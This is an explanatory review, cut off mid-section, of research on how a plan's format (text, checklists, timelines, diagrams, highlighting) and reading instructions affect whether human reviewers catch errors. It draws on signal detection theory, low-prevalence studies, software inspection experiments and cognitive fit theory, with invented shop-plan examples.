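# How the format of a plan affects whether human reviewers find its errors

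## What plan reviewers do and how error detection is measured

In plan review, a person reads a proposed course of action and accepts or rejects it before anyone carries it out. Software inspectors, pilots and control-room operators have done versions of this for decades. Many artificial intelligence (AI) tools now also write out a list of steps and wait for the user's consent before starting. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes one example, Magentic-UI, an interface for AI agents that operate a web browser. The user can edit the plan before the agent begins and must approve any irreversible action along the way.

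Human review of a plan works as a safeguard only if the reviewer notices the plan's errors. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists several existing criticisms of human oversight, including that people may rely too heavily on automated output and so miss its errors. Designers of review screens can use text, checklists, tables, timelines, diagrams and highlighting, and their choice may affect which errors reviewers find, how often they approve plans and how confident they feel.

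### One plan in five formats

A plan is an ordered set of steps, with their conditions and assumptions, for reaching a goal. Its format is how it appears to the reviewer: its notation, layout and emphasis, and any questions or checklist that come with it. A flaw is a defect in the plan itself. In an experiment, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) planted flaws in AI-written plans and sorted the flaws into wrong, missing, misordered and irrelevant steps. False assumptions are also flaws. Approval is the decision to let the plan go ahead unchanged, so sending it back for changes counts as rejection.

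In this invented example, a small shop wants to move its customer records to a new server, and a six-step plan for the move needs approval. The plan appears below in five formats.

| Format | How the plan looks |
|---|---|
| Plain text | Tell customers about tonight's pause, then stop new orders. Copy the records to the new server, connect the website to it and resume orders. Then erase the old server. |
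| Checklist | ☐ Tell customers ☐ Stop orders ☐ Copy records ☐ Connect website ☐ Resume orders ☐ Erase old server |
| Timeline | 20:00 Tell customers · 22:00 Stop orders · 22:05 Copy records · 23:30 Connect website · 23:40 Resume orders · 23:45 Erase old server |
| Diagram | Tell customers → Stop orders → Copy records → Connect website → Resume orders → Erase old server |
| Highlighted text | Tell customers about tonight's pause, then stop new orders. Copy the records to the new server, connect the website to it and resume orders. Then **erase the old server**. |

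Every version of the plan leaves out the step of checking that the copy is complete before erasing the original, so the reviewer has to notice that something is missing. Each format might help with this. The timeline puts the erasure five minutes after the shop reopens, which could prompt a reviewer to ask how anyone would know by then that the records had survived. The highlighting draws attention to the dangerous step, although it can't mark the missing check. These are only guesses, and testing them is harder than it looks because "format" covers four different things that an experimenter can change.

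Notation is the system of signs, such as sentences, boxes and arrows, or a time axis. Instructions for reading tell the reviewer what to do with the plan, such as name the assumption behind a step. Ghosh and colleagues gave some of their participants this instruction, while everyone saw the same plan. Emphasis makes some parts stand out. Content is the information on the page, and designers sometimes change it without noticing. For example, the timeline above contains clock times that the plain text lacks. If reviewers caught the missing check more often with the timeline, the cause could be the time axis or the times themselves. Separating the two would require another group that reads sentences with the times written in.

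Many studies don't include that further group. They compare an old screen with a new one that differs in layout, wording, emphasis and content, so they measure only the combined effect of these changes. That is a reasonable way to decide whether to ship the new screen, but it gives little guidance to anyone who wants to adopt just one of the changes.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI models as reviewers. Because the reviewers were not people, the study's method is more useful here than its findings. The models judged restaurant recommendations against a customer's stated criteria, with review excerpts as evidence. Within each task, the recommendation and the evidence stayed the same. The experimenters varied only the account of how an assistant had reached its answer, which ranged from none to a detailed and partly false record of checks, and a small tag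 saying which restaurant each excerpt described. Any change in the verdicts within a task therefore came from the account or the tag.

### Telling flawed plans from sound ones

A reviewer who rejects a flawed plan scores a hit, and one who approves it scores a miss. Rejecting a sound plan is a false alarm, and approving it is correct. The hit rate alone is a poor measure of skill because a reviewer who rejects every plan has a hit rate of 100%.

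Signal detection theory, a framework from the study of perception, separates skill from readiness to reject, and Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who oversee AI outputs. The theory treats each plan as arousing some degree of suspicion. Flawed plans arouse more of it on average, but the two ranges overlap, and the reviewer rejects whatever passes her threshold. With H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate, sensitivity (d′) and response bias (c) are:

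d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into the point on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the average, below which that share of the curve lies. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1.28 for 10%. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between a reviewer's average suspicion of flawed plans and of sound ones, assuming both bell curves have the same width. At d′ = 0 the reviewer cannot tell them apart. A negative c means the reviewer leans towards rejecting plans, and a positive c towards approving them. Because z is infinite at 0% and 100%, analysts move those scores slightly towards 50%; one common rule counts 10 catches out of 10 as 95%.

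Suppose now that reviewers see 100 plans, 10 of them flawed, in either format A or format B. The numbers are invented.

| | Format A | Format B |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed plans rejected (of 10) | 6 | 8 |
| Sound plans rejected (of 90) | 9 | 27 |
| Approval rate | 85% | 65% |
| d′ | 1.53 | 1.37 |
| c | 0.51 | −0.16 |

Format B's reviewers catch more flaws because they reject more plans, not because they are better at telling flawed plans from sound ones. If format A's reviewers stayed as sensitive as they are now but rejected 30% of sound plans, as format B's do, they would catch about 84% of the flaws, against B's 80%. Moving from A to B catches two more flaws but needlessly rejects 18 more sound plans, which is worthwhile if a missed flaw does more than nine times as much harm as a needless rejection. An organisation that wants that trade could also keep format A and tell its reviewers to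 be stricter. Ten flawed plans are far too few to rank the formats on sensitivity, since one more catch under A would raise its d′ to 1.81 and one fewer would lower it to 1.28.

Real displays shift the threshold in this way. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people decide whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some worked alone; others had help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. A recommendation from the AI lowered c by 0.19 to 0.34, depending on what came with it, so people needed less evidence before declaring the theme present. Overall accuracy and d′ did not differ reliably between the groups. People who explored the evidence with the AI's help but saw no recommendation had roughly the same threshold as those who worked alone. People who knew more about the task discriminated better but were no less prone to the shift. Each person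 judged only 20 puzzles, so the study could have missed a modest difference in sensitivity. Also, unlike the steps of a plan, the words in a puzzle have no order and don't depend on one another.

In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the AI reviewers caught nearly every error, whether they saw no account of the assistant's work (99.3%) or the most detailed one (100%). But as the accounts grew more elaborate, the most susceptible model went from rejecting 58% of correct answers to rejecting 96%. An evaluation that counted only caught errors would not have detected this increase. The experiment can't show whether an elaborate account makes well-hidden errors harder to find, because the evidence that exposed each error was always on the screen, which made the task too easy.

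The same study scored whether reviewers rejected the work for the right reason, which an accept-or-reject verdict doesn't show. For example, a reviewer might reject the server plan because the evening pause looks too long. On the verdict alone, her rejection counts as a hit, even though the shop still has no check on its copy. Chen and colleagues found that 98% of their reviewers' catches named the criterion that the recommendation violated. Ghosh and colleagues scored their participants' written comments against the known flaws. Both tests are stricter than the verdict alone and fit the purpose of review better, since a rejection helps mainly when the reviewer identifies what to repair.

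### Why rare flaws escape

In an experiment, half or more of the plans may contain a flaw. The share is probably much lower in ordinary work, and people can miss things simply because they are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in 2005 with visual search, in which people look for a target among similar objects. Observers missed a much larger share of the targets when targets were rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that in later experiments, making targets rarer could by itself raise the miss rate from 10% to 30% or 40%.

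A leading explanation is that when targets are rare, people demand more evidence before calling something a target and give up the search sooner. Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift in c towards answering "absent" (1.8 standard deviations) and no reliable change in d′. Smaller studies tended to show bigger shifts, a common sign that weak results went unpublished, so the true shift may well be smaller. In simple laboratory searches, people also miss targets because they press the usual key out of habit after a long run of "absent" answers. They can catch such slips if they get a chance to correct their last response. Plan reviewers working through a long queue may press the approve button out of the same habit.

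Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. About 1% of the cases screened in that period showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases showed cancer, they missed 12%. False alarms were somewhat more common in the laboratory (27% against 20%), though that difference could be due to chance. By the formulas above, these rates give a d′ of about 1.37 in the clinic and 1.79 in the laboratory, so a shifted threshold may not fully explain the difference in misses. However, as Evans and colleagues acknowledge, the setting changed along with the frequency of cancer. The clinic figures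 also pool the single readings of 14 people.

Detection depends on how often each kind of target appears, as well as on how often targets appear overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from an airport-screening game in which players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Similarly, a plan reviewer who sees wrong dates every week and a missing safety check once a year may be more likely to overlook the missing check.

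This effect may not carry over to plans, because a missing step has no location and reading for sense differs from scanning a picture. Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift in studies where people were told after every trial whether they had been right, and plan reviewers seldom learn that so quickly. In some tasks where people classify one ambiguous item at a time, rarity without feedback makes them call more things targets, not fewer. We therefore don't know the direction of the effect in plan review. Still, three of the five plans in Ghosh and colleagues' experiment contained a flaw, and it would be rash to expect the same hit rate from an office worker who meets one flawed plan in fifty.

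According to Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, forcing people to wait before answering did not remove the low-prevalence effect, and neither did showing them which parts of a display they had not yet looked at. Mixing in extra trials with known targets did help. In the first experiment, students searched for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the ordinary displays. Adding 50 trials with known answers and feedback raised detection in the ordinary trials, with almost no false alarms. In a later experiment, the benefit depended on how often the added targets matched the kind that people were looking for. Planting flawed plans in a review queue might help reviewers in the same way, but planting wrong dates would probably do little to help them notice missing checks.

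### Confidence, overreliance and automation bias

Reviewers also differ in how well their confidence tracks their correctness. Researchers usually check this calibration by grouping verdicts by stated confidence and counting how many in each group were right. A well-calibrated reviewer is right on about 80% of the verdicts they give with 80% confidence. The Brier score averages the squared difference between the stated probability that a verdict is correct and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. At 90% confidence, the squared difference is 0.01 for a correct verdict and 0.81 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better.

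Averages can hide the errors that matter most. Format A's reviewers in the invented example gave 87 correct verdicts out of 100. If they felt 90% sure of every verdict, their overall calibration would look excellent, even though they were just as sure about the four flawed plans they let through. Such misplaced confidence shows up only when the missed flaws are examined separately. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did this with a redesigned display of an agent's work, and found higher confidence in the agent among people who had missed its errors. A reviewer's confidence is most useful when it drops on the cases she gets wrong, because a colleague can then recheck them. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a theoretical paper that shares only its main title with Chen and colleagues' study, calls this property metacognitive sensitivity. Its analysis of AI advisers indicates that a less accurate adviser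 whose confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones can sometimes help people more than a more accurate adviser without that ability.

Confidence ratings also depend on whether reviewers are asked about the plan or about their own verdict. The two ratings match when a reviewer approves the plan, but a reviewer who is certain that a plan is bad has high confidence in her verdict and very little in the plan.

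Overreliance means accepting a machine's output when it is wrong. For machine-written plans, it amounts to the miss rate, and Ghosh and colleagues measured it as the share of flawed plans that participants accepted. They called the rejection of sound plans underreliance. Neither measure shows why a reviewer erred. A reviewer who accepted a flawed plan may have trusted the machine, or may have searched the plan carefully and still missed the flaw.

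Automation bias is one explanation. The reviewer relies on an automated cue instead of searching for errors herself, so she misses what the automation misses and accepts what it gets wrong. In the server plan, the bold type on "erase the old server" might lead her to examine that step, decide that erasing an old machine is reasonable, and stop reading. Automation bias would be a plausible diagnosis only if reviewers who saw the same plan without the highlighting found the missing check more often, since a high miss rate with the highlighting would not prove it by itself.

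## Requirements and designs inspected with checklists or from assigned viewpoints

Since the 1990s, software engineers have tested ways of reading requirements and designs for errors. These documents resemble plans more closely than mammograms or word puzzles do. A requirements document describes what a system must do, and a design describes how its parts will do it. As in a plan, the statements depend on one another, and something important may be missing. Most experiments kept the document the same and varied the instructions for reading it. Inspectors listed defects and did not vote on whether to approve the document, so the experiments measured the share of known defects they found. Few experimenters reported false alarms, which makes it hard to tell inspectors who read better from those who just report more problems.

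### From the meeting to solitary reading

Michael Fagan of IBM published the classic procedure for software inspection in 1976. *The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper that favours giving the job to AI coding agents, lists its six stages. In planning, an organiser picks the document and the inspectors. In the overview, the inspectors learn what the document is for, and in preparation each studies it alone. In the inspection, they meet under a moderator, agree on a list of defects and throw out false alarms. The author repairs the defects in rework, and someone checks the repairs in follow-up.

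Fagan wanted the team to find defects during the meeting. Later studies showed that meetings uncover few defects that inspectors haven't already found alone, so researchers concentrated on individual reading and compared several ways of doing it.

| Reading method | What the inspector receives | What the inspector does |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | The document | Reads as experience suggests |
| Checklist-based | A list of questions or defect types | Answers each question, usually with yes or no |
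| Perspective-based | A role, such as tester or user, with instructions | Builds something that role would need, such as a set of tests, and notes the problems that come up |
| Usage-based | Descriptions of users' tasks, most important first | Follows each task through the document |

Suppose the requirements for a cash machine include the sentence "The machine keeps the card after three wrong PINs." A reviewer using a checklist might have to check whether the requirement gives every number it needs, uses clear terms and contradicts no other requirement. She would find no problem with this one, because it gives the number of wrong PINs, everyone knows what a PIN is, and no other requirement mentions wrong PINs.

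A colleague reads the same sentence from a tester's viewpoint. In *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*, Basili, Green and colleagues (1996) tell the tester to write tests for each requirement and, while doing so, to ask whether he has all the information he needs and whether a programmer could understand the requirement differently. In his first test, a customer enters three wrong PINs in a row, and the machine should keep the card. In his second, a customer enters two wrong PINs and then the right one, and the next day enters another wrong one. He can't write down the expected result, because the requirement doesn't specify whether a correct PIN resets the count. A checklist could expose the same omission with a question about when each count resets, but its author would have had to think of counts beforehand. The tester would have missed the omission if he had stopped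 after one test.

The same method could be used on the shop's server plan. A reviewer who had to write a test for "copy the records" would need a way to tell a complete copy from a partial one, and might then notice the missing check. This is a guess, because the inspection experiments used software documents.

### Professionals reading from assigned viewpoints

Basili and colleagues tried the method on software developers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, 12 of them in 1994 and 14 others in 1995. Each developer first reviewed two requirements documents with NASA's usual method, which relied on typical concerns that the organisation had collected over the years. Two days later, each learned to read as a designer, a tester or a user and reviewed two different documents. One document each day was general (a cash machine or a parking garage) and the other described NASA flight software.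 Everyone worked alone, so the researchers estimated what teams would find by pooling the lists of three readers. For the second day's reviews, each team had one reader per role.

| Share of defects found | One reader, usual method | One reader, perspective | Team of three, usual method | Team of three, perspectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994, general documents | 21% | 25% | 44% | 53% |
| 1994, NASA documents | 14% | 13% | 30% | 31% |
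| 1995, general documents | 25% | 32% | 48% | 62% |
| 1995, NASA documents | 47% | 51% | 79% | 85% |

In 1995, the perspective teams did better on both kinds of document, and the differences were statistically significant. Among single readers, only the 1995 gain on the general documents was significant. Practice may also explain these gains, because everyone used the usual method first and a perspective second. Basili and colleagues chose this order because people who have learned a strict procedure can't easily go back to reading as they did before. They also had no group that used the usual method on both days.

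Other changes between the two runs mattered more than the reading method. For 1995 the researchers shortened the NASA documents, which had run to 27 pages, added a training session on them, and moved the developers from their desks to a classroom. Single readers using the usual method then found 47% of the defects in the NASA documents, up from 14% in 1994. The people and the documents differed, so the figures don't isolate any one cause, but no assigned role added more than eight points to a single reader's average. Designers of a review screen might therefore consider the length of the plan first.

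Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich (1999), in *An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading*, ran three studies at Bosch Telecom in Germany, each with 20 professional developers. Every developer inspected one piece of code with a checklist of 27 questions and another from the perspective of a tester or a code analyst. To deal with the practice problem, half of them used the checklist first. The testers made up test cases and worked out by hand what the code would do with them. The analysts wrote down what each function did and compared this with the specification. The researchers then paired a tester with an analyst and compared the errors they found from these perspectives with those the same two people had found using the checklist.

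The pairs found more defects with perspectives than with the checklist in all three studies, by 0.4 to 1.1 standard deviations. Average detection rates ranged from 58% to 78%, depending on the study and method. If the methods were equally good, results this favourable to perspectives would occur about once in a thousand times. (The paper reports a far smaller probability, 0.000016, which matches a calculation with 2 degrees of freedom, but its formula requires 6.) Perspectives also took less time per defect, although in the first study each reader spent 146 minutes using them and 115 using the checklist. Of the 60 developers, 34 named the checklist as the easiest method and only 11 named perspectives.

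*Using Inspection Technology in Object-oriented Development Projects* (Laitenberger, Atkison and El Emam, 2000) later extended the comparison to design diagrams in the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard notation for software designs. Eighteen practitioners worked in teams of three, each with a designer, a tester and an implementer. The implementer checked whether the design contained everything needed to build the system. Teams found 58% of the defects when they read from these perspectives and 43% when they used checklists. They spent 56 minutes per defect with perspectives and 132 with checklists. With only six teams, the size of the advantage is very uncertain.

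These experiments can't show which part of the method helped. A perspective reader has a role, follows a procedure and has to produce something on paper, while a checklist reader may answer 27 questions without writing down any reasoning. The gain at Bosch could have come from the writing. The Bosch studies had no pairs in which both people read as testers, so they couldn't isolate how much the difference in roles contributed.

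### Why the checklist teams won in Osaka

Sabaliauskaite, Matsukawa and colleagues got the opposite result for teams in *An Experimental Comparison of Checklist-Based Reading and Perspective-Based Reading*. In December 2001, 59 third-year students at Osaka University inspected UML diagrams of a seminar system or a hospital system, each with 15 planted defects. The 21 checklist readers found 70% of the defects on average, and the 38 perspective readers found 69%. When the researchers grouped the students into simulated teams of three, the checklist teams found more defects than the perspective teams.

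The near-equal individual scores are misleading because checklist readers received all the diagrams, while perspective readers received only those that suited their role. Checklist readers spent 63 minutes at 6.2 minutes per defect, so each found about ten defects. Perspective readers spent 51 minutes at 10.2 minutes per defect, so each found about five. The 69% figure makes sense only as a share of the defects in the diagrams each perspective reader saw.

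This also explains much of the team result. Seven of the 15 defects were in diagrams that only one of the three roles inspected, whereas all three members of a checklist team inspected every diagram. If each reader catches 70% of the defects in the diagrams she inspects, and the readers' misses are unrelated, three people inspecting the same diagram will together catch 97%. The experiment therefore gives a reason not to divide a document too finely, but it is a weak test of whether a role helps someone read the parts she is given.

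Sabaliauskaite and colleagues compared about 66 billion combinations of simulated teams, and the checklist teams did better in 98% of them. Every combination reuses the same 59 students, so the huge number of comparisons adds no new evidence about how other people would perform.

### Whether different viewpoints find different defects

The NASA results only weakly support the main argument for assigning roles, which is that a tester and a designer will notice different things. In the 1995 run, designers reading the cash-machine document found 11 defects in total. Only two of these were missed by both other roles, and five were found by all three. The roles overlapped far more on the NASA documents.

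A rough calculation also suggests that the perspective teams did better mostly because each member found more defects, and only a little because the roles reduced overlap. If a single reader finds a share p of the defects, three readers who work independently on equally hard defects should find 1 − (1 − p)³. For the general documents in 1995, this predicts 57% for teams using the usual method and 69% for perspective teams. The actual figures were 48% and 62%. Both kinds of team fell short because their members found many of the same defects, but the perspective teams fell short by slightly less.

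Fabbri, Maldonado and colleagues (2004), in *Data Analysis of the First Two PBR Replications in Readers Project*, repeated the part of the experiment that used general documents with two groups of 18 Brazilian students, replacing NASA's usual method with a checklist. Students found 14% of the defects when they read from an assigned perspective and 12% when they used the checklist. Chance could explain this difference and the differences between simulated teams.

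Their data show how easily a small sample can exaggerate the differences in what the roles find. In the first group, three students read the cash-machine document from each role's perspective. Together they found 21 defects, of which all three roles caught only two. With the second group's readers included, all three roles caught ten of 25. When each reader finds about one defect in eight, even readers with identical instructions will produce different lists. A convincing test would compare mixed teams with teams whose members all had the same role.

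Regnell, Runeson and Thelin published *Are the Perspectives Really Different?* in 2000. A later paper with two of the same authors cites it to support the point that assigning perspectives doesn't always keep the overlap between readers small.

Fabbri and colleagues' breakdown by type of defect is more suggestive. Students had 468 chances to report an omission with each method, counting one chance per student for each omission in a document they read. Perspective readers reported 57 and checklist readers 34, so even the perspective readers missed 88%. Checklist readers reported more contradictions between sentences, 39 to 26 out of 252 chances. This pattern fits the cash-machine example, in which a tester notices missing information because he needs it. The evidence is still weak, because the students always used the checklist first and comparing six types of defect is likely to produce some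 differences by chance.

### Reading in order of importance

All these scores count every listed defect equally, whether it is a misspelt label or a fatal error. Usage-based reading is based on the view that some defects matter more than others. In *An Experimental Comparison of Usage-Based and Checklist-Based Reading*, Thelin, Runeson and Wohlin gave 23 master's students in Sweden the design of a taxi-management system with 38 known faults. Eleven students received use cases (descriptions of what users do with the system) ranked by importance to the user, and traced each one through the design. The other 12 had an 18-item checklist.

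The use-case readers found 75% more of the most critical faults than the checklist readers, including one that prevented the operator from logging in. They also found their first fault after 54 minutes on average, 20 minutes sooner than the checklist group. The checklist readers found more of the minor faults, though that difference could be due to chance. This trade-off is sensible if time is short, but it depends on how the faults and use cases are ranked. The researchers ranked both by importance to users, so the test favoured the kind of faults that the use-case method prioritises. The use-case readers also had information about users' tasks in a form that the checklist readers lacked.

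Thelin, Runeson and Regnell gave 27 students use cases either in order of importance or in random order. The students with the ranked order found significantly more of the most critical faults. Because only the order differed, this is one of the few results that a designer could apply directly, by having reviewers start with the parts of a plan where an error would do the most harm.

Thelin, Andersson and colleagues later repeated the comparison with checklists and confirmed the advantage for critical faults, but two of them had also worked on the original experiment. The closest thing to an outside check is *A partial replication of Thelin et al.'s Usage Based Reading experiment*, in which seven people used the method and did slightly better than the original use-case readers. It had no checklist group, so it is evidence of how well people can use the method, but not of whether the method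 beats a checklist.

### Who ran the studies and who wrote the checklist

The results for perspectives look best in experiments by people who developed or promoted them. Laitenberger co-wrote the NASA paper and led both the Bosch studies and the design study. Such researchers may train people better in their own method, or write its instructions more carefully than the rival checklist. However, Basili co-wrote the Brazilian report, which found no reliable difference, so allegiance can't be the whole explanation. In that study, local staff did the training, and the participants were students, many with little industrial experience.

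Checklists also vary in quality. The Bosch list came from earlier checklists and books on the C programming language, and the researchers deliberately kept it general. Thelin and colleagues found no industrial checklist that suited their design, so they adapted one from an earlier experiment. The Osaka researchers wrote their own 20 questions with the known weaknesses of checklists in mind, and the reviewers who used them did well. A checklist built from an organisation's own record of past defects would be harder for perspective-based reading to beat than any of these.

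The wider literature doesn't settle the matter. Sabaliauskaite and colleagues report that Wohlin and co-workers pooled 21 data sets from requirements inspections and 10 from code inspections, and that checklists performed better than both unaided and perspective-based reading. But pooled comparisons mix different documents, people and training, and the difference between the two NASA runs shows how much those can matter.

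### Checklists in code review today

Most organisations have replaced Fagan's procedure with modern code review, a lighter process in which a colleague uses a software tool to read and comment on each proposed change when it suits her. *The End of Code Review* cites research by Bacchelli and Bird showing that these comments mostly concern style, small improvements and the author's intentions. Reviewers are less reliable at catching deep errors of logic.

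A checklist may not change this. In some older experiments, reviewers found no more defects with a checklist than without one, though in at least one study, undergraduates using a checklist found more defects and raised half as many false alarms. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested checklists in an online experiment with 150 people, most of them professional software engineers. Everyone reviewed the same 160 lines of code for registering users on a website. The code contained two security flaws: it could write a user's password into an error log, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, a method that attackers have long known how to break.

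One group received no special instructions. A second was told that the researchers were interested in security. Two more groups were told the same and also had to work through a checklist, either a realistic one with 22 questions or a short one with seven questions, all relevant to the code.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found the weak protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 3% | 21% |
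| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with 22 questions | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with 7 questions | 41 | 46% | 68% |

Simply asking reviewers to look for security problems greatly increased the share of flaws they found, and adding a checklist did not reliably increase it further. Braz and colleagues describe reviewers given any of the security instructions as eight times more likely to find a flaw, but that figure compares odds. The share of flaws found rose about four and a half times, from 12% to 54%. The checklist finding is less firm than it sounds, because the estimates for the logged password are compatible with the long checklist either cutting the odds of finding it by more than half or nearly quadrupling them.

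Two features of the experiment limit how far its result applies to plan review. Every reviewer saw flawed code, so the experiment can't show whether the request made people better at spotting security flaws or only quicker to suspect them. The request also named the type of flaw that was present. Reviewers told to look for security problems may well pay less attention to other errors, such as a wrong date, but the experiment couldn't measure this because the researchers had removed every other defect they knew of. A similar request on a plan approval screen, such as "Check what this plan deletes", would help only if the plan's error involved a deletion.

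For *Code Review Comprehension* (2025), researchers observed code reviewers whom colleagues had recommended as especially good, and found that they read opportunistically, adapting how they read to each change. A checklist that every reviewer must answer from top to bottom could interfere with this, or could catch what they would otherwise skip. The order of the material can also matter. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) describes an experiment in which reviewers who read the tests before the program found more defects in the tests and the same share in the program.

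### What a checklist leaves out

Inspectors usually build a checklist from defects that they or others have met before, so it has no question that would lead a reader to a new kind of defect. In their Bosch paper, Laitenberger and colleagues name this as the first weakness of checklists. It is most serious for omissions, because a question about each step of a plan covers only the steps that are there. Someone has to foresee what might be missing and add a separate question for it.

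Readers can still notice things that no question covers. Basili and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which each reader followed instructions for finding one class of defects in a requirements document. Those readers found about 35% more defects than readers who used a checklist or no aid, and they were no worse at finding defects outside their assigned class. Readers can also miss a flaw that a question does cover. In Braz and colleagues' experiment, the seven-question list had an item for the logged password, but 22 of the 41 people who used the list missed that flaw.

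General wording is part of the problem. One of the Bosch questions was "Are all constants used correctly?", which gives the reader no method for finding out and no way to show afterwards that she tried. Defects spread over several places are also hard to find because the reader has to hold the relevant passages in mind, even if a checklist tells her to compare them. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) lists reasoning about such defects as a task that can exceed a code reviewer's working memory, and the 2021 literature review reports that reviewers with more working memory find more of these defects.

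Reviewers can't find some defects from the document alone. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026) tests this with 47 software design documents, each with three omitted decisions, three defects visible on the page and three conflicts with requirements that appear only in an earlier conversation. The experiment's design assumes that reviewers without access to the conversation will find few of those conflicts. The same can happen with a plan. If the shop's owner had said last week that orders must never stop on a Friday evening, and the reviewer wasn't there, neither a checklist nor a tester's role would help her see that the plan breaks this rule unless the rule was also on the screen.

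## Account and clinical data judged from graphs, tables and text

Unlike most of the inspection experiments, studies in business schools and hospitals have asked everyone the same question and varied whether the data appeared as a graph, a table or text. These tasks test how well people read information and make judgments from it, but seldom require anyone to search for a flaw, so the results apply only partly to plan review. Still, the studies led to a theory of when a format helps, and several found that people preferred a format that led them to worse decisions.

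### Bank accounts as graphs and tables

Early experiments gave conflicting results on whether graphs or tables were better. In 1991 Iris Vessey, an information systems researcher, proposed that it depends on the question people are trying to answer. Vessey and Galletta (1991), in *Cognitive Fit*, tested this on 128 business students, who saw a year of deposits and withdrawals as a line graph or a table. Symbolic questions asked for exact values, and spatial questions asked how values related to one another. Under Vessey's theory, people should answer symbolic questions faster and more accurately with tables, and spatial questions faster and more accurately with graphs.

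Urbaczewski and Koivisto (2008), in *The Importance of Cognitive Fit in Mobile Information Systems*, repeated the experiment with 82 students using mobile phones. One symbolic question, for example, asked for the withdrawals in April, while a spatial question asked in which month deposits and withdrawals differed most. The table gives average times and scores out of five for sets of five questions.

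| | Table: time | Table: score | Graph: time | Graph: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991, symbolic questions | 72 s | 4.97 | 138 s | 4.01 |
| 1991, spatial questions | 105 s | 4.48 | 81 s | 3.31 |
| Phones, symbolic questions | 37 s | 4.88 | 73 s | 4.53 |
| Phones, spatial questions | 115 s | 4.52 | 90 s | 4.41 |

Three of the four predictions held in both experiments. Tables were faster and more accurate for exact values, and graphs were faster for comparisons. The fourth prediction, that graphs would also make comparisons more accurate, did not hold. In 1991, students answering comparison questions lost an average of 1.69 points out of five with graphs and 0.52 with tables. Each average comes from only 16 students, but a rough calculation suggests the gap is too large to be due to chance. The gap almost disappeared on phones. Answering 24 seconds sooner with a graph would help a plan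 reviewer little if it also made her more likely to be wrong.

The phone experiment gave partial credit, so an answer of 43 when the correct value was 40 earned 0.7 of a point. Graph readers therefore lost some of their points on exact values for small misreadings. In a plan, a misreading that small matters mainly when a figure is close to a limit.

### Translating between a format and a question

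Cognitive fit theory explains these results by whether the format matches the question. *The Effects of Interruptions, Task Complexity, and Information Presentation* (Speier, Vessey and Valacich, 2003) describes tables as suited to calculation with separate values and graphs as suited to comparison by eye. Questions also call for one of these two kinds of reasoning. When the format matches the question, the reader can work directly from the display. Otherwise she has to translate, for example by estimating numbers from the height of a line, which takes time and gives her more chances to make a mistake.

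Independent research supports the first link in the chain. In a 1989 experiment, *The Effect of Task Demands and Graphical Format on Information Processing Strategies*, the display format influenced how people gathered and weighed information before making a choice. *Developing a Decision Support System Using the Cognitive Fit Approach* (Christiaens, Wets and Vanthienen, 1998) cites related research in which people tended to use only the information on display and often ignored anything they would have had to convert. A reviewer given a format poorly suited to the task might therefore skip a check instead of doing it slowly.

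The shop from the earlier example now wants to refit its sales floor, and its invented plan has five steps.

| Step | Days | Cost | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear the room | 1–2 | £300 | £400 |
| 2. Sand the floor | 3–5 | £650 | £700 |
| 3. Paint the walls | 5–7 | £900 | £900 |
| 4. Fit new shelves | 8–9 | £1,260 | £1,200 |
| 5. Bring back the stock | 10 | £200 | £250 |

The theory would recommend a timeline for checking whether two steps overlap, which is a spatial question. On a timeline with a bar for each step, the reviewer would see the bars for sanding and painting side by side on day 5. With the table, she has to compare the last day of each step with the first day of the others. The theory would recommend a table for checking whether step 4 exceeds its budget, which is a symbolic question, because the two numbers are next to each other there. On a bar chart, she would have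 to notice that one bar was 5% taller than another.

The theory assumes that the reader already has a question, but a plan reviewer often doesn't know what to ask. This plan has no step for sealing the sanded floor before the shelves go on it. Neither question would reveal that omission, and the theory doesn't predict which format would make a reviewer think of it. Even the overlap between sanding and painting looks like a flaw only to someone who realises that sanding will put dust in the wet paint.

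Looking for errors is also harder than looking up answers. In *Spreadsheet Presentation and Error Detection*, Galletta, Hartzel and colleagues (1996) note that people in earlier studies found few of the errors in spreadsheets, even when explicitly looking for them. By contrast, the students in the 1991 experiment got nearly every exact value right with a table.

### Harder tasks and interruptions

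Speier and her co-authors tested the theory on harder tasks. They gave 136 undergraduates four production management tasks, showing the data in tables to some students and in graphs to the others. The complex symbolic task was to rank possible sites for a facility by cost, which took up to 18 calculations. In the complex spatial task, students chose production levels for four products and adjusted them to reduce the total cost.

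In half the groups, students were also interrupted four times during each task by a message that their manager wanted a small extra job done immediately. The other students did the same extra jobs before or after the main tasks. Scores are percentages of the best possible result.

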